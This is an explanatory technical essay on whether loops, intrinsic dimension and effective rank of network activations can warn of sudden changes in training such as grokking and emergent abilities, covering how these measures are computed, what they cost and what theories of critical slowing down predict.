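# Can geometric and topological summaries of activations warn of sudden changes during training?

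## Sudden changes in training and what counts as a warning

A neural network learns through many small adjustments, and for most of training its performance improves gradually. But sometimes an ability that was absent for thousands of adjustments appears within a short stretch, while the training loss, the number engineers watch most closely, hardly changes. Researchers have looked for measurements that would warn of these sudden changes. Some candidates describe the shape of the network's internal activity, such as whether the numbers it computes form loops, how many dimensions they fill, and how many directions carry most of their variation. If that shape changed before the behaviour did, tracking it during training could give developers a warning with little extra computation.

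### Steps, checkpoints and activations

A neural network computes its outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. In each training step, a program feeds the network some examples, computes the loss (a score of how wrong the outputs were), and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Most of the evidence on early warnings comes from researchers who went back to a series of checkpoints and measured each one.

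When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so a thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points, which is the layer's representation of those inputs. Researchers usually use the same inputs, called a probe set, at every checkpoint, so that any change in the cloud comes from the network. Some studies instead measure the cloud formed by the rows of the embedding matrix, a table of weights with one vector for each token. The network looks up these vectors before it computes anything, and their cloud exists without any input.

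### Grokking

The clearest example of a sudden change comes from a toy problem in which a network learns to add two numbers from 0 to 96, subtracting 97 if the total is 97 or more, so that 50 plus 60 makes 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a small network on 1,882 of these sums with their answers and held back the other 7,527 as a test. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4, so it can learn the structure of addition only from the examples.

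In their baseline run, the network got every training sum right by step 1,000. Test accuracy then stayed at about 20 per cent for thousands of steps, which the paper calls "near chance", although random guessing among 97 answers would score about 1 per cent. Test accuracy passed 99 per cent only at step 33,000. This delayed generalization is called grokking, a name that Power, Burda and colleagues introduced in *Grokking* (2022). The main example in *Grokking* used division instead of addition and had a far longer gap. The network reached near-perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps but took close to 1,000,000 to reach near-perfect accuracy on the unseen equations.

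The length of the gap depends heavily on the set-up. Power and colleagues found that the two accuracy curves stay close together when there is plenty of training data. On one of their tasks, with 25 to 30 per cent of the equations in the training set, removing a further 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. The gap also varies with the random seed that sets the starting weights. Manir and Rupa repeated their baseline with five seeds. Four runs generalized, after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalized when training stopped at step 400,000. With four layers instead of two, none of the five runs generalized.

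The plateau in test loss before a sudden drop is interesting for forecasting because the network can be changing internally during it. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analysed a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that had learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 at 113, from 30 per cent of the pairs. The finished network uses its embedding matrix to place each number at an angle on a circle, and it adds numbers by adding their angles. It does this at five frequencies at once. The researchers then measured how well earlier checkpoints did with only those frequencies, and how badly they did without them. The network was memorizing up to epoch 1,400. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the circular mechanism grew while the test loss stayed flat. The test loss dropped only after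 that, as weight decay, a constant pressure towards small weights, gradually removed the memorized answers.

So the inside of the network changed thousands of steps before its behaviour did. But Nanda and colleagues could compute their measures only because they already had the finished network and knew its five frequencies, and they add that they had no way to predict when the jump would come. A summary of shape requires less prior knowledge, because a circle is a loop at any frequency, and one can search for loops without knowing what the network uses them for.

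### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

With large language models, the usual term is emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the standard definition, which covers any ability that large models have and small ones lack. Three-digit addition is a well-known case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) collects figures in which a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) gets 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion gets 80 per cent. These are three separate models, each measured at the end of its own training, so the figures show a jump over model size but not whether the largest model learned addition suddenly or gradually. An alarm inside a single training run could detect only a jump that happens during that run.

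Showing that a change is abrupt over training steps requires checkpoints from a single run. The classic example is in-context learning, the use of earlier text in a passage to predict later text, which researchers measure by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer showed the same sudden improvement. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the benefit from context rose from under 0.15 nats, a unit of loss, to about 0.4. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that this change appears as only a small bump on the overall loss curve. A transition is a large change in behaviour within a short stretch of one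 run, such as this one or grokking.

Size and training time are still connected. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, all three scored about 25 per cent, no better than guessing, until their training loss fell to roughly 2.2, when their scores began to rise. Larger models reach a lower loss on the same amount of data, so a threshold in loss will look like a threshold in size to anyone who sees only finished models.

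Are the jumps real? In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of them come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the rest. If only a completely correct answer earns credit, then

accuracy = p^L.

If an answer is L = 5 tokens long and the chance p of getting each token right rises evenly from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, exact-match accuracy, p^L, rises from 0.2 per cent to 3, 17 and 59 per cent, which on a graph looks like an ability switching on. The average number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls steadily from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Small tests make the change look more sudden, because a model with p = 0.3 would most likely get none of a hundred questions right. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the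 emergent abilities that annotators had identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Their evidence concerns model size, but the same algebra applies to a single run, where p rises with training steps.

Some jumps appear even in continuous metrics. In grokking, for example, the test loss also drops suddenly. Du and colleagues replaced MMLU accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and performance still stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold as before. One of their other continuous metrics, the Brier score (a squared error on the predicted probabilities), started to improve earlier. They discount this because the score can fall without any gain on the task, but it is an awkward exception because the Brier score is one of the metrics under which Schaeffer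 and colleagues saw jumps disappear. Berti and colleagues also doubt that metrics that give partial credit are always better. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 would get credit for having only one digit wrong, even though it is off by 7,000.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models at each size, differing only in their seeds. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, success and failure, even when the models were scored with a continuous loss. As models grew, the chance of success rose fairly smoothly, but any single run tended to land in one cluster or the other. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss into separate losses for groups of similar examples and found frequent breakthroughs that the averaged curve had hidden.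 Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others, and that nobody yet knows which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

### Leading, coincident and lagging signals

Economists classify indicators as leading, coincident or lagging, and the same terms can describe warning signals in training. In a hypothetical run of 40,000 steps with a checkpoint every 500, the network fits its training set by step 1,000, but its test accuracy stays low until it passes 50 per cent at step 20,000. That crossing is the event. Researchers choose an alarm level in advance and compute a number from the activations at each checkpoint. If the number reaches the alarm level at step 14,000, the signal is leading, with a lead time of 6,000 steps. If it reaches that level at step 20,000, the signal is coincident, and at step 23,000 it is lagging. If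 it never reaches that level, the alarm has missed the event.

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs in which no sudden change occurs. Suppose ten more runs reach step 40,000 without generalizing, and the number crosses the alarm level in three of them. The false-alarm rate is then 30 per cent. Without such runs, a lead time means little, because an alarm that went off at step 1,000 in every run would have a lead time of 19,000 steps here and would never miss a change, but would be useless. The failed seeds in Manir and Rupa's experiments could serve as these runs. An alarm also needs a time window within which the change must occur for the alarm to count as correct. Their slowest successful run generalized at step 212,000, so without a window, an alarm at step 14,000 would count as correct despite being 198,000 steps early.

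A curve that bends at the transition may help explain what happened, but it gives no warning. By step 20,000 of the invented run, the event is already visible in the test accuracy. Often a change in the curve can be recognized only later than a plot of the finished run suggests. If the curve peaks at step 19,000 and then falls, the value at step 19,000 is at first only the highest so far. An observer who waits for three lower values before calling it a peak will do so at step 20,500, when the event is over. A plot of the finished run will show a lead of 1,000 steps that nobody could have used. Wide spacing between checkpoints causes the same problem on a larger scale. Du and colleagues saved checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens, and the whole in-context learning transition that Kendiukhov describes would be over before the first save.

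The definition of the event can also make a signal look like an early warning when it isn't one. In the example of five-token answers, a signal that followed p exactly would start rising long before exact-match accuracy rose noticeably, but it would rise at the same time as p. A fair test therefore compares the signal with the most sensitive behavioural measure that takes a similar amount of compute.

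The other problem is hindsight. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations that internal changes come before behavioural ones are retrospective: researchers study the finished model, find the structure that mattered, and trace it back through the saved checkpoints. Knowing when the change happened makes it much easier to pick a signal and an alarm level that seem to precede it.

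### Testing during training

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers commit to light-touch evaluations throughout a model's lifecycle, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says these take place at "appropriate trigger points" during development and training and after release, with a full assessment of every systemic risk before the model goes on the market. A transition that takes a few billion tokens could easily begin and end between two trigger points.

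More frequent testing would help, but someone has to write the questions, run each checkpoint to produce answers, and grade them. A test also detects only the abilities it covers, so an arithmetic exam will not reveal that a model has learned to write malware. Barez and colleagues add that a clean result at an intermediate checkpoint offers limited assurance about the final model when a little more training can bring a new capability. Kendiukhov wants safety work to move from auditing finished models to monitoring them during training, and hopes to find the precursors of unsafe behaviour early enough to intervene.

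A signal that takes little compute would be useful here. A developer can summarize the shape of a network's activations by passing a fixed probe set through it, without grading answers or guessing which ability is coming. The summary cannot identify the ability either, so the developer would most plausibly use it to decide when to run tests that take more compute. In the full procedure that Barez and colleagues sketch, a developer sets a quantity's acceptable range and the response to a breach in advance, monitors the quantity at checkpoints, intervenes when it leaves that range, and then tests the model again. Studies have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale.

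## How loops, dimension and rank are measured, and what they cost

Passing a probe set through a checkpoint produces one table of activations per layer, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a row typically has 4,096 entries. Each summary below turns a table into a number that a developer can plot against training steps. Persistent homology treats the rows as a cloud of points and records its clusters and loops. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a small region of the cloud. Effective rank and the participation ratio count the directions in which the cloud is wide. Twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 show how much these numbers can differ.

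### Loops

To find loops, a program draws an edge between any two points at most a distance t apart and fills in the triangle between any three points that are all at most t from one another. It then gradually increases t, so new edges and triangles appear and the old ones stay. The result at each t is the Vietoris–Rips complex, which *Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) defines as the collection of all sets of points whose diameter (the largest distance between two members) is at most t. This definition also covers sets of four or more points, but loops depend only on edges and triangles.

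Neighbours on the twelve-point circle are 2 sin 15° = 0.518 apart, so the points are all separate below t = 0.518. At t = 0.518 twelve edges join them into a ring around an empty middle, and the loop is born. Each point also joins the points two places away at t = 1 and three places away at t = 1.414, but the new triangles all lie near the rim, so the middle stays open. At t = 1.732 points four places apart join. Three of these edges form a triangle that covers the centre, and the loop dies. Its persistence is death minus birth, 1.732 − 0.518 = 1.214.

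A persistence diagram plots each loop as a point, with its birth on the horizontal axis and its death on the vertical axis. Loops that vanish almost as soon as they appear lie near the diagonal, and researchers usually treat them as noise. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) summarize the diagram with the maximum H1 persistence, which is the lifetime of the longest-lived loop, and the total H1 persistence, which is the sum of all the loops' lifetimes. (H1 refers to loops and H0 to clusters.) These two numbers can be very different. Before the networks in their study generalized, the longest-lived loop lasted about 0.08 while the total was about 20, so at least 250 short loops must have contributed to it. A change in the total may therefore have little to do with any one visible loop.

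To calculate births and deaths, software builds a large matrix that records which edges border which triangles, then simplifies it much as one would solve a system of linear equations. Each edge that closes a loop is paired with the triangle that fills it. Nearly all of these pairs are trivial, meaning the triangle appears at the same distance as the edge. In one benchmark cloud of 2,000 points, Bauer counted 1,386,646 pairs, of which 576 had a persistence above zero. His program, Ripser, saves time and memory mainly by recognizing trivial pairs early and by recomputing parts of the matrix instead of storing them. It also stops once the distance is large enough for one point to reach all the others, because no hole can persist beyond that distance.

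Under that stopping rule, a single stray input can sharply reduce a loop's persistence. If a thirteenth point lies at the centre of the circle, it is at distance 1 from all the others, so the loop dies at t = 1 instead of 1.732 and its persistence drops by 60 per cent, from 1.214 to 0.482. Persistence also depends on the number of points. Six evenly spaced points on the same circle give 0.73, and a hundred give 1.69, mainly because denser points join up sooner.

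Persistence also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation doubles all the births and deaths, although the shape stays the same. Weight decay could therefore shrink the loops in an embedding matrix without changing how the points are arranged. Tang and colleagues centre and normalize each cloud before looking for loops, which makes checkpoints comparable, but a study that normalizes differently will get different values.

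### Intrinsic dimension

A circle lies in a plane, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number, the angle, is enough to locate any point on it. *Lizard Brain*, a 2020 article on the structure of complex datasets, notes that intrinsic dimension has no agreed mathematical definition for a cloud of data. Some methods count how quickly the number of points in a ball rises with its radius, and others look for the smallest flat subspace that holds most of the data. The studies of grokking that measure intrinsic dimension mostly use TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours", which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017).

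TwoNN needs only two distances per point: r1, to its nearest neighbour, and r2, to its second nearest. Suppose the points lie at random on a surface of dimension d, with a density that is roughly constant over short distances. A ball of radius r2 around a point has exactly one other point inside it, and that point is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The volume of a d-dimensional ball is proportional to its radius raised to the power d. So the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r2/m of the centre is (1/m)^d. Writing μ for the ratio r2/r1, this means

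P(μ > m) = m^(−d), or equivalently F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d),

where F(μ) is the share of points whose ratio is at most μ. Facco and colleagues get the same formula by a longer route, through the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours. The density has dropped out, which is the main attraction of the method. On a curve (d = 1), half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. On a surface (d = 2) a quarter do, and in ten dimensions only one in 1,024, so the ratios crowd towards 1 as the dimension rises.

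Taking logarithms gives −log(1 − F(μ)) = d log μ, a straight line through the origin with slope d. To estimate d, a program computes the ratio for each of the N points, sorts the ratios, gives the i-th smallest the value F = i/N, and fits that line. A few very large ratios can spoil the fit. In a test on 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme values, Facco and colleagues got an estimate of 6.05. Discarding the 10 per cent of points with the highest ratios raised it to 22.16. On a 14-dimensional cube, the same cut changed the estimate only from 14.09 to 13.91. They made the cut a standard part of the method.

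TwoNN fails on the twelve-point circle because its formula assumes randomly scattered points, and these are evenly spaced. Each point has two nearest neighbours at exactly the same distance, so μ = 1 and log μ = 0. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) writes the estimator as an average of −log(1 − F(μ))/log μ, which here means dividing by zero. Slightly irregular spacing would avoid the division by zero, but the estimate could still be far too high. If the median ratio were 1.05, the estimate would be around log 2/log 1.05 = 14, for a curve of dimension 1.

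Trained networks can produce this kind of regularity. If the numbers were perfectly spaced on the circles in Nanda and colleagues' network, the numbers k steps above and below any given number would be equally far from it, so there would be tied distances throughout the embedding matrix. Tang and colleagues partly avoid the problem because they look for loops in the embedding matrix but estimate dimension from a later layer's activations.

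TwoNN has a global and a local form. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Neural Network Ensembles* (2025) describes the global form, which treats the ratios as independent of one another and pools those from the whole cloud into one line fit, giving a single dimension. In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) use the local form, which runs TwoNN separately on each token and its L nearest neighbours, then averages the results. Both forms rely on very short distances, but only the global form requires all regions of the cloud to share one dimension.

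In language models, local dimension probably varies between tokens. In the last layer of RoBERTa, a language model whose activations have 768 coordinates, Ruppik and colleagues found a median local dimension near 7, with the middle half of tokens between about 5.5 and 8. The mean over tokens doesn't show this spread. It could fall because local dimension dropped in every region, or because it dropped sharply in only a few.

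### Rank and the eigenvalues

Rank measures begin with the covariance matrix. Take the activations as a matrix F with M rows, one per input, and d columns, and subtract each column's mean. The covariance matrix is then

Σ = FᵀF / M.

The eigenvalues λ1, λ2, ..., λd of the covariance matrix are the variances of the cloud along d perpendicular directions. The first direction captures as much variance as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. The algebraic rank is the number of eigenvalues above zero. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, consider it too rigid for practical use, because rounding errors can turn a zero eigenvalue into a tiny positive number and raise the rank by one. The algebraic rank also gives a direction with a millionth of the variance the same weight as the widest one.

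Smoother measures weight each direction by its share of the variance, p_i = λ_i / (λ1 + ... + λd). Two are common:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

participation ratio = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank and the participation ratio both equal k. Otherwise the participation ratio is lower, because squaring gives the largest eigenvalues more weight. For the eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the algebraic rank is 5. The largest has a 1/2 share of the total and the other four have 1/8 each, so the entropy is ln 4 and the effective rank is 4.0. The participation ratio is 8²/(16 + 4) = 3.2. The points on the circle vary equally in two directions, so both measures give 2, although the curve has dimension 1. A curve that winds through many directions could have an effective rank in the hundreds and still have dimension 1.

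The name RankMe can mean two calculations. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) applies the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, as above. Garrido and colleagues, who coined the name, apply it to the singular values of the activation matrix, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues. In the example, the square roots are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which give 4.76 instead of 4.0. This version gives a higher value on the same data because taking square roots reduces the differences between directions. Curves from the two versions may bend at similar places, but an alarm level set on one would be wrong for the other.

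Li and colleagues also track how fast the eigenvalues fall. They found that the eigenvalues of language models roughly follow a power law,

λ_i ∝ i^(−α),

where λ_i is the i-th largest. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −α. A small α means that the variance is spread over many directions, and a large α that a few directions hold most of it, so α tends to rise when effective rank falls. Unlike effective rank, it doesn't depend on how many coordinates the layer has, which helps when comparing models of different widths.

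α describes the eigenvalues well only if they follow a power law. A line fitted to the eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 on log-log axes gives α = 0.82 and predicts a steady fall from 2.9 to 0.8, which matches neither the peak nor the flat tail. Garrido and colleagues found that in image networks the power law fitted well when the representation used many directions, but poorly when it had collapsed onto a few. A collapse is one of the changes an alarm might have to detect, so researchers who see a sudden move in α should check the eigenvalues themselves.

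### What else moves the numbers

The estimated dimension can change with the number of points sampled, even when the network stays the same. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 further directions. When they ran TwoNN on subsets of about 1,000 points, it gave 2, the correct dimension. With larger subsets the estimate rose, because the nearest neighbours were so close that noise made up much of the distance between them. They recommend repeating the estimate on subsets of different sizes and looking for a range in which it holds steady. Using the same number of points at every checkpoint removes only part of the problem. If a cloud contracts during training while its noise stays the same size, the estimated dimension can rise for the same reason.

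One remedy is to use more distant neighbours. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the TwoNN formula to ratios of the distances to these neighbours. The resulting estimators are less sensitive to noise and can show how the dimension changes with the distance scale. Local estimates also depend on the neighbourhood size L. Ruppik and colleagues found that the values scatter widely when L is small and become smoother as it grows, and they settled on 128 neighbours for text and 64 for arithmetic. When they added artificial noise to RoBERTa's activations, the mean local dimension was more robust than the global estimate at low noise levels, but the estimates shifted by more than 1 at the highest level they tried. They treat the values as relative, comparing them with the same model's starting point rather than with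 another architecture.

A rank estimate can be too low if it uses too few inputs. After centring, M inputs can vary in at most M − 1 directions, so 2,000 inputs cannot give a rank above 1,999, even in a layer with 4,096 coordinates. Garrido and colleagues found that 10,000 images were enough to reach more than 95 per cent of the final effective rank in a layer with 2,048 outputs, or about five inputs per coordinate. If the same ratio held for 4,096 coordinates, a researcher would need about 20,000 inputs. The requirement may be lower in language models, where a few directions often hold most of the variance. Li and colleagues used 15,000 sequences and saw the same pattern of rises and falls over training when they varied the number and length of the sequences. A smaller sample may therefore be enough to show when the rank starts to rise or fall, but not to measure its value accurately.

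The result can depend on which layer is measured. In one of Tang and colleagues' networks, total persistence rose in the embedding matrix as the network generalized but fell in the third hidden layer, so the two measurements, taken alone, would have led to opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues, however, found the same sequence of changes in effective rank at every depth they checked, and they use the last layer to represent the whole network. Researchers should therefore fix the layer, like the alarm level, in advance.

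The researcher must also decide which of a text's tokens become points. Li and colleagues take only the last token of each sequence. Its activations in the last layer determine the model's prediction of the next token, and it is the only position whose activations can depend on the entire text. Ruppik and colleagues sample tokens from all positions, which yields far more points per text but also duplicates. In a model that reads from left to right, the activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so every text that begins with "The" produces the same point there. Two identical points have r1 = 0, which makes the ratio r2/r1 infinite or undefined, so the researchers delete duplicates first. Near-duplicates remain, and they raise the ratio and lower the estimated dimension.

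A single outlying direction can dominate all of these measures. If the activations along the first direction in the example become ten times larger, their variance grows by a factor of 100 and the eigenvalues become 400, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The effective rank drops from 4.0 to 1.07 and the participation ratio from 3.2 to 1.02, although the other four directions have not changed. The large direction also dominates the distances between points, so it largely determines which points count as neighbours. Rescaling the directions to equal variance would prevent this, but it would also make every cloud appear to use all its directions equally.

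A direction with large variance need not be important. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting directions from the representation and then giving the models SciQ, a set of science questions with four options each. OLMo-2 7B, an openly released language model, scored 97.0 per cent with all directions, 96.6 per cent without the ten of largest variance, and 15.5 per cent with only those ten, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The five other models they tested showed the same pattern. So the directions that contribute most to the effective rank were almost irrelevant to this task, and a model could gain or lose an ability in the remaining directions while the effective rank barely changed.

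### Computing cost

Most of the cost of monitoring a large model comes from running it. As a rule of thumb, passing one token through a network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because the program must also work backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each weight. A probe set of 2,000 sequences of 512 tokens has 1,024,000 tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the forward passes take

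2 × (7 × 10^9) × (1.024 × 10^6) ≈ 1.4 × 10^16 operations.

One training step on 4 million tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^6) ≈ 1.7 × 10^17 floating-point operations, so the probe needs about 8.5 per cent as much computation as a step. Running it every 1,000 steps would add less than 0.01 per cent to the training computation. Using the 15,000 sequences that Li and colleagues used would take at most about two-thirds as much computation as one step.

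What comes next depends on the measure and on the number of points. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, gives the cost of the rank measures for N points with d coordinates as proportional to Nd² for the covariance matrix plus d³ for its eigenvalues. A search for nearest neighbours compares all pairs of points, so Ruppik and colleagues put its cost at dN². Loops are the most demanding, because the number of possible triangles among N points is about N³/6. For a single layer with 4,096 coordinates, the probe set gives these figures:

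| | Last token of each sequence (2,000 points) | Every token (1,024,000 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for the covariance matrix | 7 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Operations for its eigenvalues (order of magnitude) | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| Operations for all pairwise distances | 3 × 10^10 | 9 × 10^15 |
| Possible triangles | 1.3 × 10^9 | 1.8 × 10^17 |

With one point per sequence, every computation in the table is tiny compared with the forward passes. With one point per token, the covariance matrix takes about 0.25 per cent as many operations as the forward passes, and a program can build it up batch by batch without storing the activations. The pairwise distances for one layer would take more than half as many operations as the forward passes and fill about 2 terabytes, and there would be too many triangles to process. Measuring loops in a large probe set therefore requires picking a few thousand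 points first, which loses some detail.

The software is fast for clouds of that size. Bauer timed Ripser on a desktop computer with the benchmark cloud of 2,000 points. Ripser found all the loops in 2.4 seconds using 97 megabytes of memory, while another program, Eirene, took 95 seconds and 8 gigabytes. Ripser also handled 50,000 points on a doughnut-shaped surface in about two minutes, but only because Bauer ignored distances above 0.15. Such a cap would cut short the long-lived loops that matter most here. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) describes a version for graphics processors and notes that memory can become the bottleneck because the number of triangles grows quickly.

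The times researchers report from actual networks are less favourable, because those networks are small. Tang and colleagues trained each of their models in 8 to 10 minutes on a laptop's GPU. Finding the loops took about 2 minutes per model on the CPU, and estimating local dimension took about 6, so the analysis took nearly as long as the training. Ruppik and colleagues, who measured dimension frequently, used 48 CPU core-hours for each grokking run. For networks like these, checking test accuracy directly takes far less computation. The analysis takes a smaller share of the computation in larger networks, because the work in a forward pass grows with the number of parameters, while the work in a neighbour search grows only with the width of the layer.

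Sampling can reduce the computing time further. Once the network had fitted its data, Kazanskii computed the eigenvalues at every training step to push its rank down. Dividing the average running time by the average number of steps gives about 0.09 seconds per step with all 2,822 training examples, 0.04 with a quarter of them, and 0.04 with no eigenvalue computation. The intervention worked about as well with a quarter of the examples as with all of them. A rough spectrum was evidently good enough to steer this network, which had 128 coordinates per layer, but steering a network is a different task from measuring it precisely.

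These measurements need not slow training, because a separate machine can analyse a saved checkpoint while training continues, but the analysis delays any warning. In Ruppik and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the forward passes took about 10 minutes and the dimension estimate about 20, so a warning would arrive about half an hour after the checkpoint was saved.

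## When theory says an abrupt change should give notice

A warning that arrives half an hour late is still useful if the network starts to change thousands of steps before its behaviour does. Some systems in physics and ecology show early changes of this kind, recovering more and more slowly from small disturbances as a sudden change approaches. Two recent theories apply similar reasoning to training.

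### Critical slowing down

Suppose a quantity x rests at 0. Random shocks push it away, and a restoring pull brings it back at rate k:

dx/dt = −kx + noise.

After a single shock, x shrinks by a factor of e^(−kt) in time t, so recovery takes roughly 1/k. Under constant shocks x never settles. If σ is the strength of the noise, the fluctuations have

variance = σ²/(2k)

autocorrelation at lag s = e^(−ks),

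where the autocorrelation is the correlation between x and its own value s time units later. If k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance grows tenfold, from 0.5σ² to 5σ², and the autocorrelation at a lag of one unit rises from 0.37 to 0.90. The average of x stays at 0 throughout, so only the larger, slower fluctuations show that the pull is weakening. This effect is critical slowing down.

The fluctuations also become harder to measure as k falls. Over 100 time units, an estimate of their variance is as accurate as one from about 100 independent readings when k = 1, but only about 10 when k = 0.1, because neighbouring readings are more alike. The estimate's typical error rises from 14 to 45 per cent. A tenfold rise in variance would still be clear, but a 50 per cent rise could be due to chance.

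In training, x could be the network's position along one direction in weight space, with noise from the random choice of examples at each step. The learning rate scales every adjustment, so it affects both the noise and the pull. Halving a small learning rate roughly halves the variance. It also halves the pull per step, which raises the autocorrelation between steps even though the shape of the loss hasn't changed. Developers usually vary the learning rate during a run, so anyone looking for critical slowing down should check that variance and autocorrelation rise together.

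### Continuous changes and jumps

Whether k falls before a change depends on the kind of change. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (Hagstrom and Levin, 2021) describes a ball in a landscape of valleys, where k corresponds to the curvature of the valley floor. In a second-order, or continuous, phase transition, the floor flattens until k reaches 0, and the ball then moves gradually away from its old position. For example, when a magnet cools with no outside field, its magnetization grows gradually from zero. The slowing as k falls gives ample notice of such a transition, but the change that follows is not abrupt.

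A first-order phase transition involves two valleys. The second becomes deeper than the first, but the ball stays where it is until a large enough shock carries it over the ridge. The first valley doesn't have to flatten, so variance and autocorrelation can stay the same right up to the jump. Diamond is an extreme case, because graphite has lower energy than diamond under everyday conditions, but the barrier between them is so high that diamonds last practically forever.

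The abrupt changes that people most want to foresee look like first-order transitions, but the usual warning signs belong to second-order ones. Hagstrom and Levin point to the spinodal instability as a case where an abrupt change can still give warning. The ball's first valley becomes shallower until it disappears, so the ball slows down before it rolls a long way. Strong noise can knock the ball over the shrinking ridge early and spoil the warning. Hagstrom and Levin add that these indicators have performed poorly in real systems, partly because researchers set alarm levels using systems they already knew would change abruptly, which leads to many false alarms.

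### Which kind training resembles

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a grokking network is stuck behind a ridge. They trained a linear network (one whose layers only multiply and add) with 170 weights on data with two features to learn. From random starting weights it learned both in about 10 epochs. When they started it from weights at which it had learned only one, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other. The average time to escape, τ, followed the law that chemists use for reactions:

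ln τ = constant + barrier height / temperature,

where the "temperature" is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Over a tenfold range of learning rates, a straight line fitted the results closely (R² = 0.991).

If grokking is a noise-driven escape over a barrier, there may be nothing to detect in advance. With a fixed barrier and fixed noise, the chance of escape is the same at every step, so a network that has trained for 5,000 epochs without escaping is no closer to escaping than one that has just started.

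But the experiment shows only that a trap can cause a long delay, because the researchers put the network in the trap themselves. Other evidence counts against random escape. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 using all the training examples at every step. This removes the noise from random batches, yet the transformers still grokked. Three seeds grokked after 8,900 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 864. Random escape over a fixed barrier would give a standard deviation about as large as the mean. Manir and Rupa's delays, which ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, look more like random escape, but four runs are too few to tell.

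Physicists also disagree about whether the barrier exists. Ersoy and Wiesner recount that Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel proposed that grokking is a first-order transition with an entropy barrier, meaning that few weight settings lead to the general solution. Zhang and colleagues then looked for that barrier, found none, and compared grokking to the slow settling of glass.

A network can also linger near a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in most directions but downwards in at least one. Ersoy and colleagues (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, found that saddle points produce transitions between models that recognize different sets of digits. Leaving a saddle can look sudden even when it is gradual. If a useful component starts at a millionth of its final size and grows by 0.1 per cent a step, it takes about 11,500 steps to reach a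 tenth of that size, then only about 2,300 more to reach all of it. On a logarithmic scale, its growth would be visible from the start, but only to someone who knew which component to measure. This resembles the plateau that Nanda and colleagues described, during which the circular mechanism grew while test loss stayed flat.

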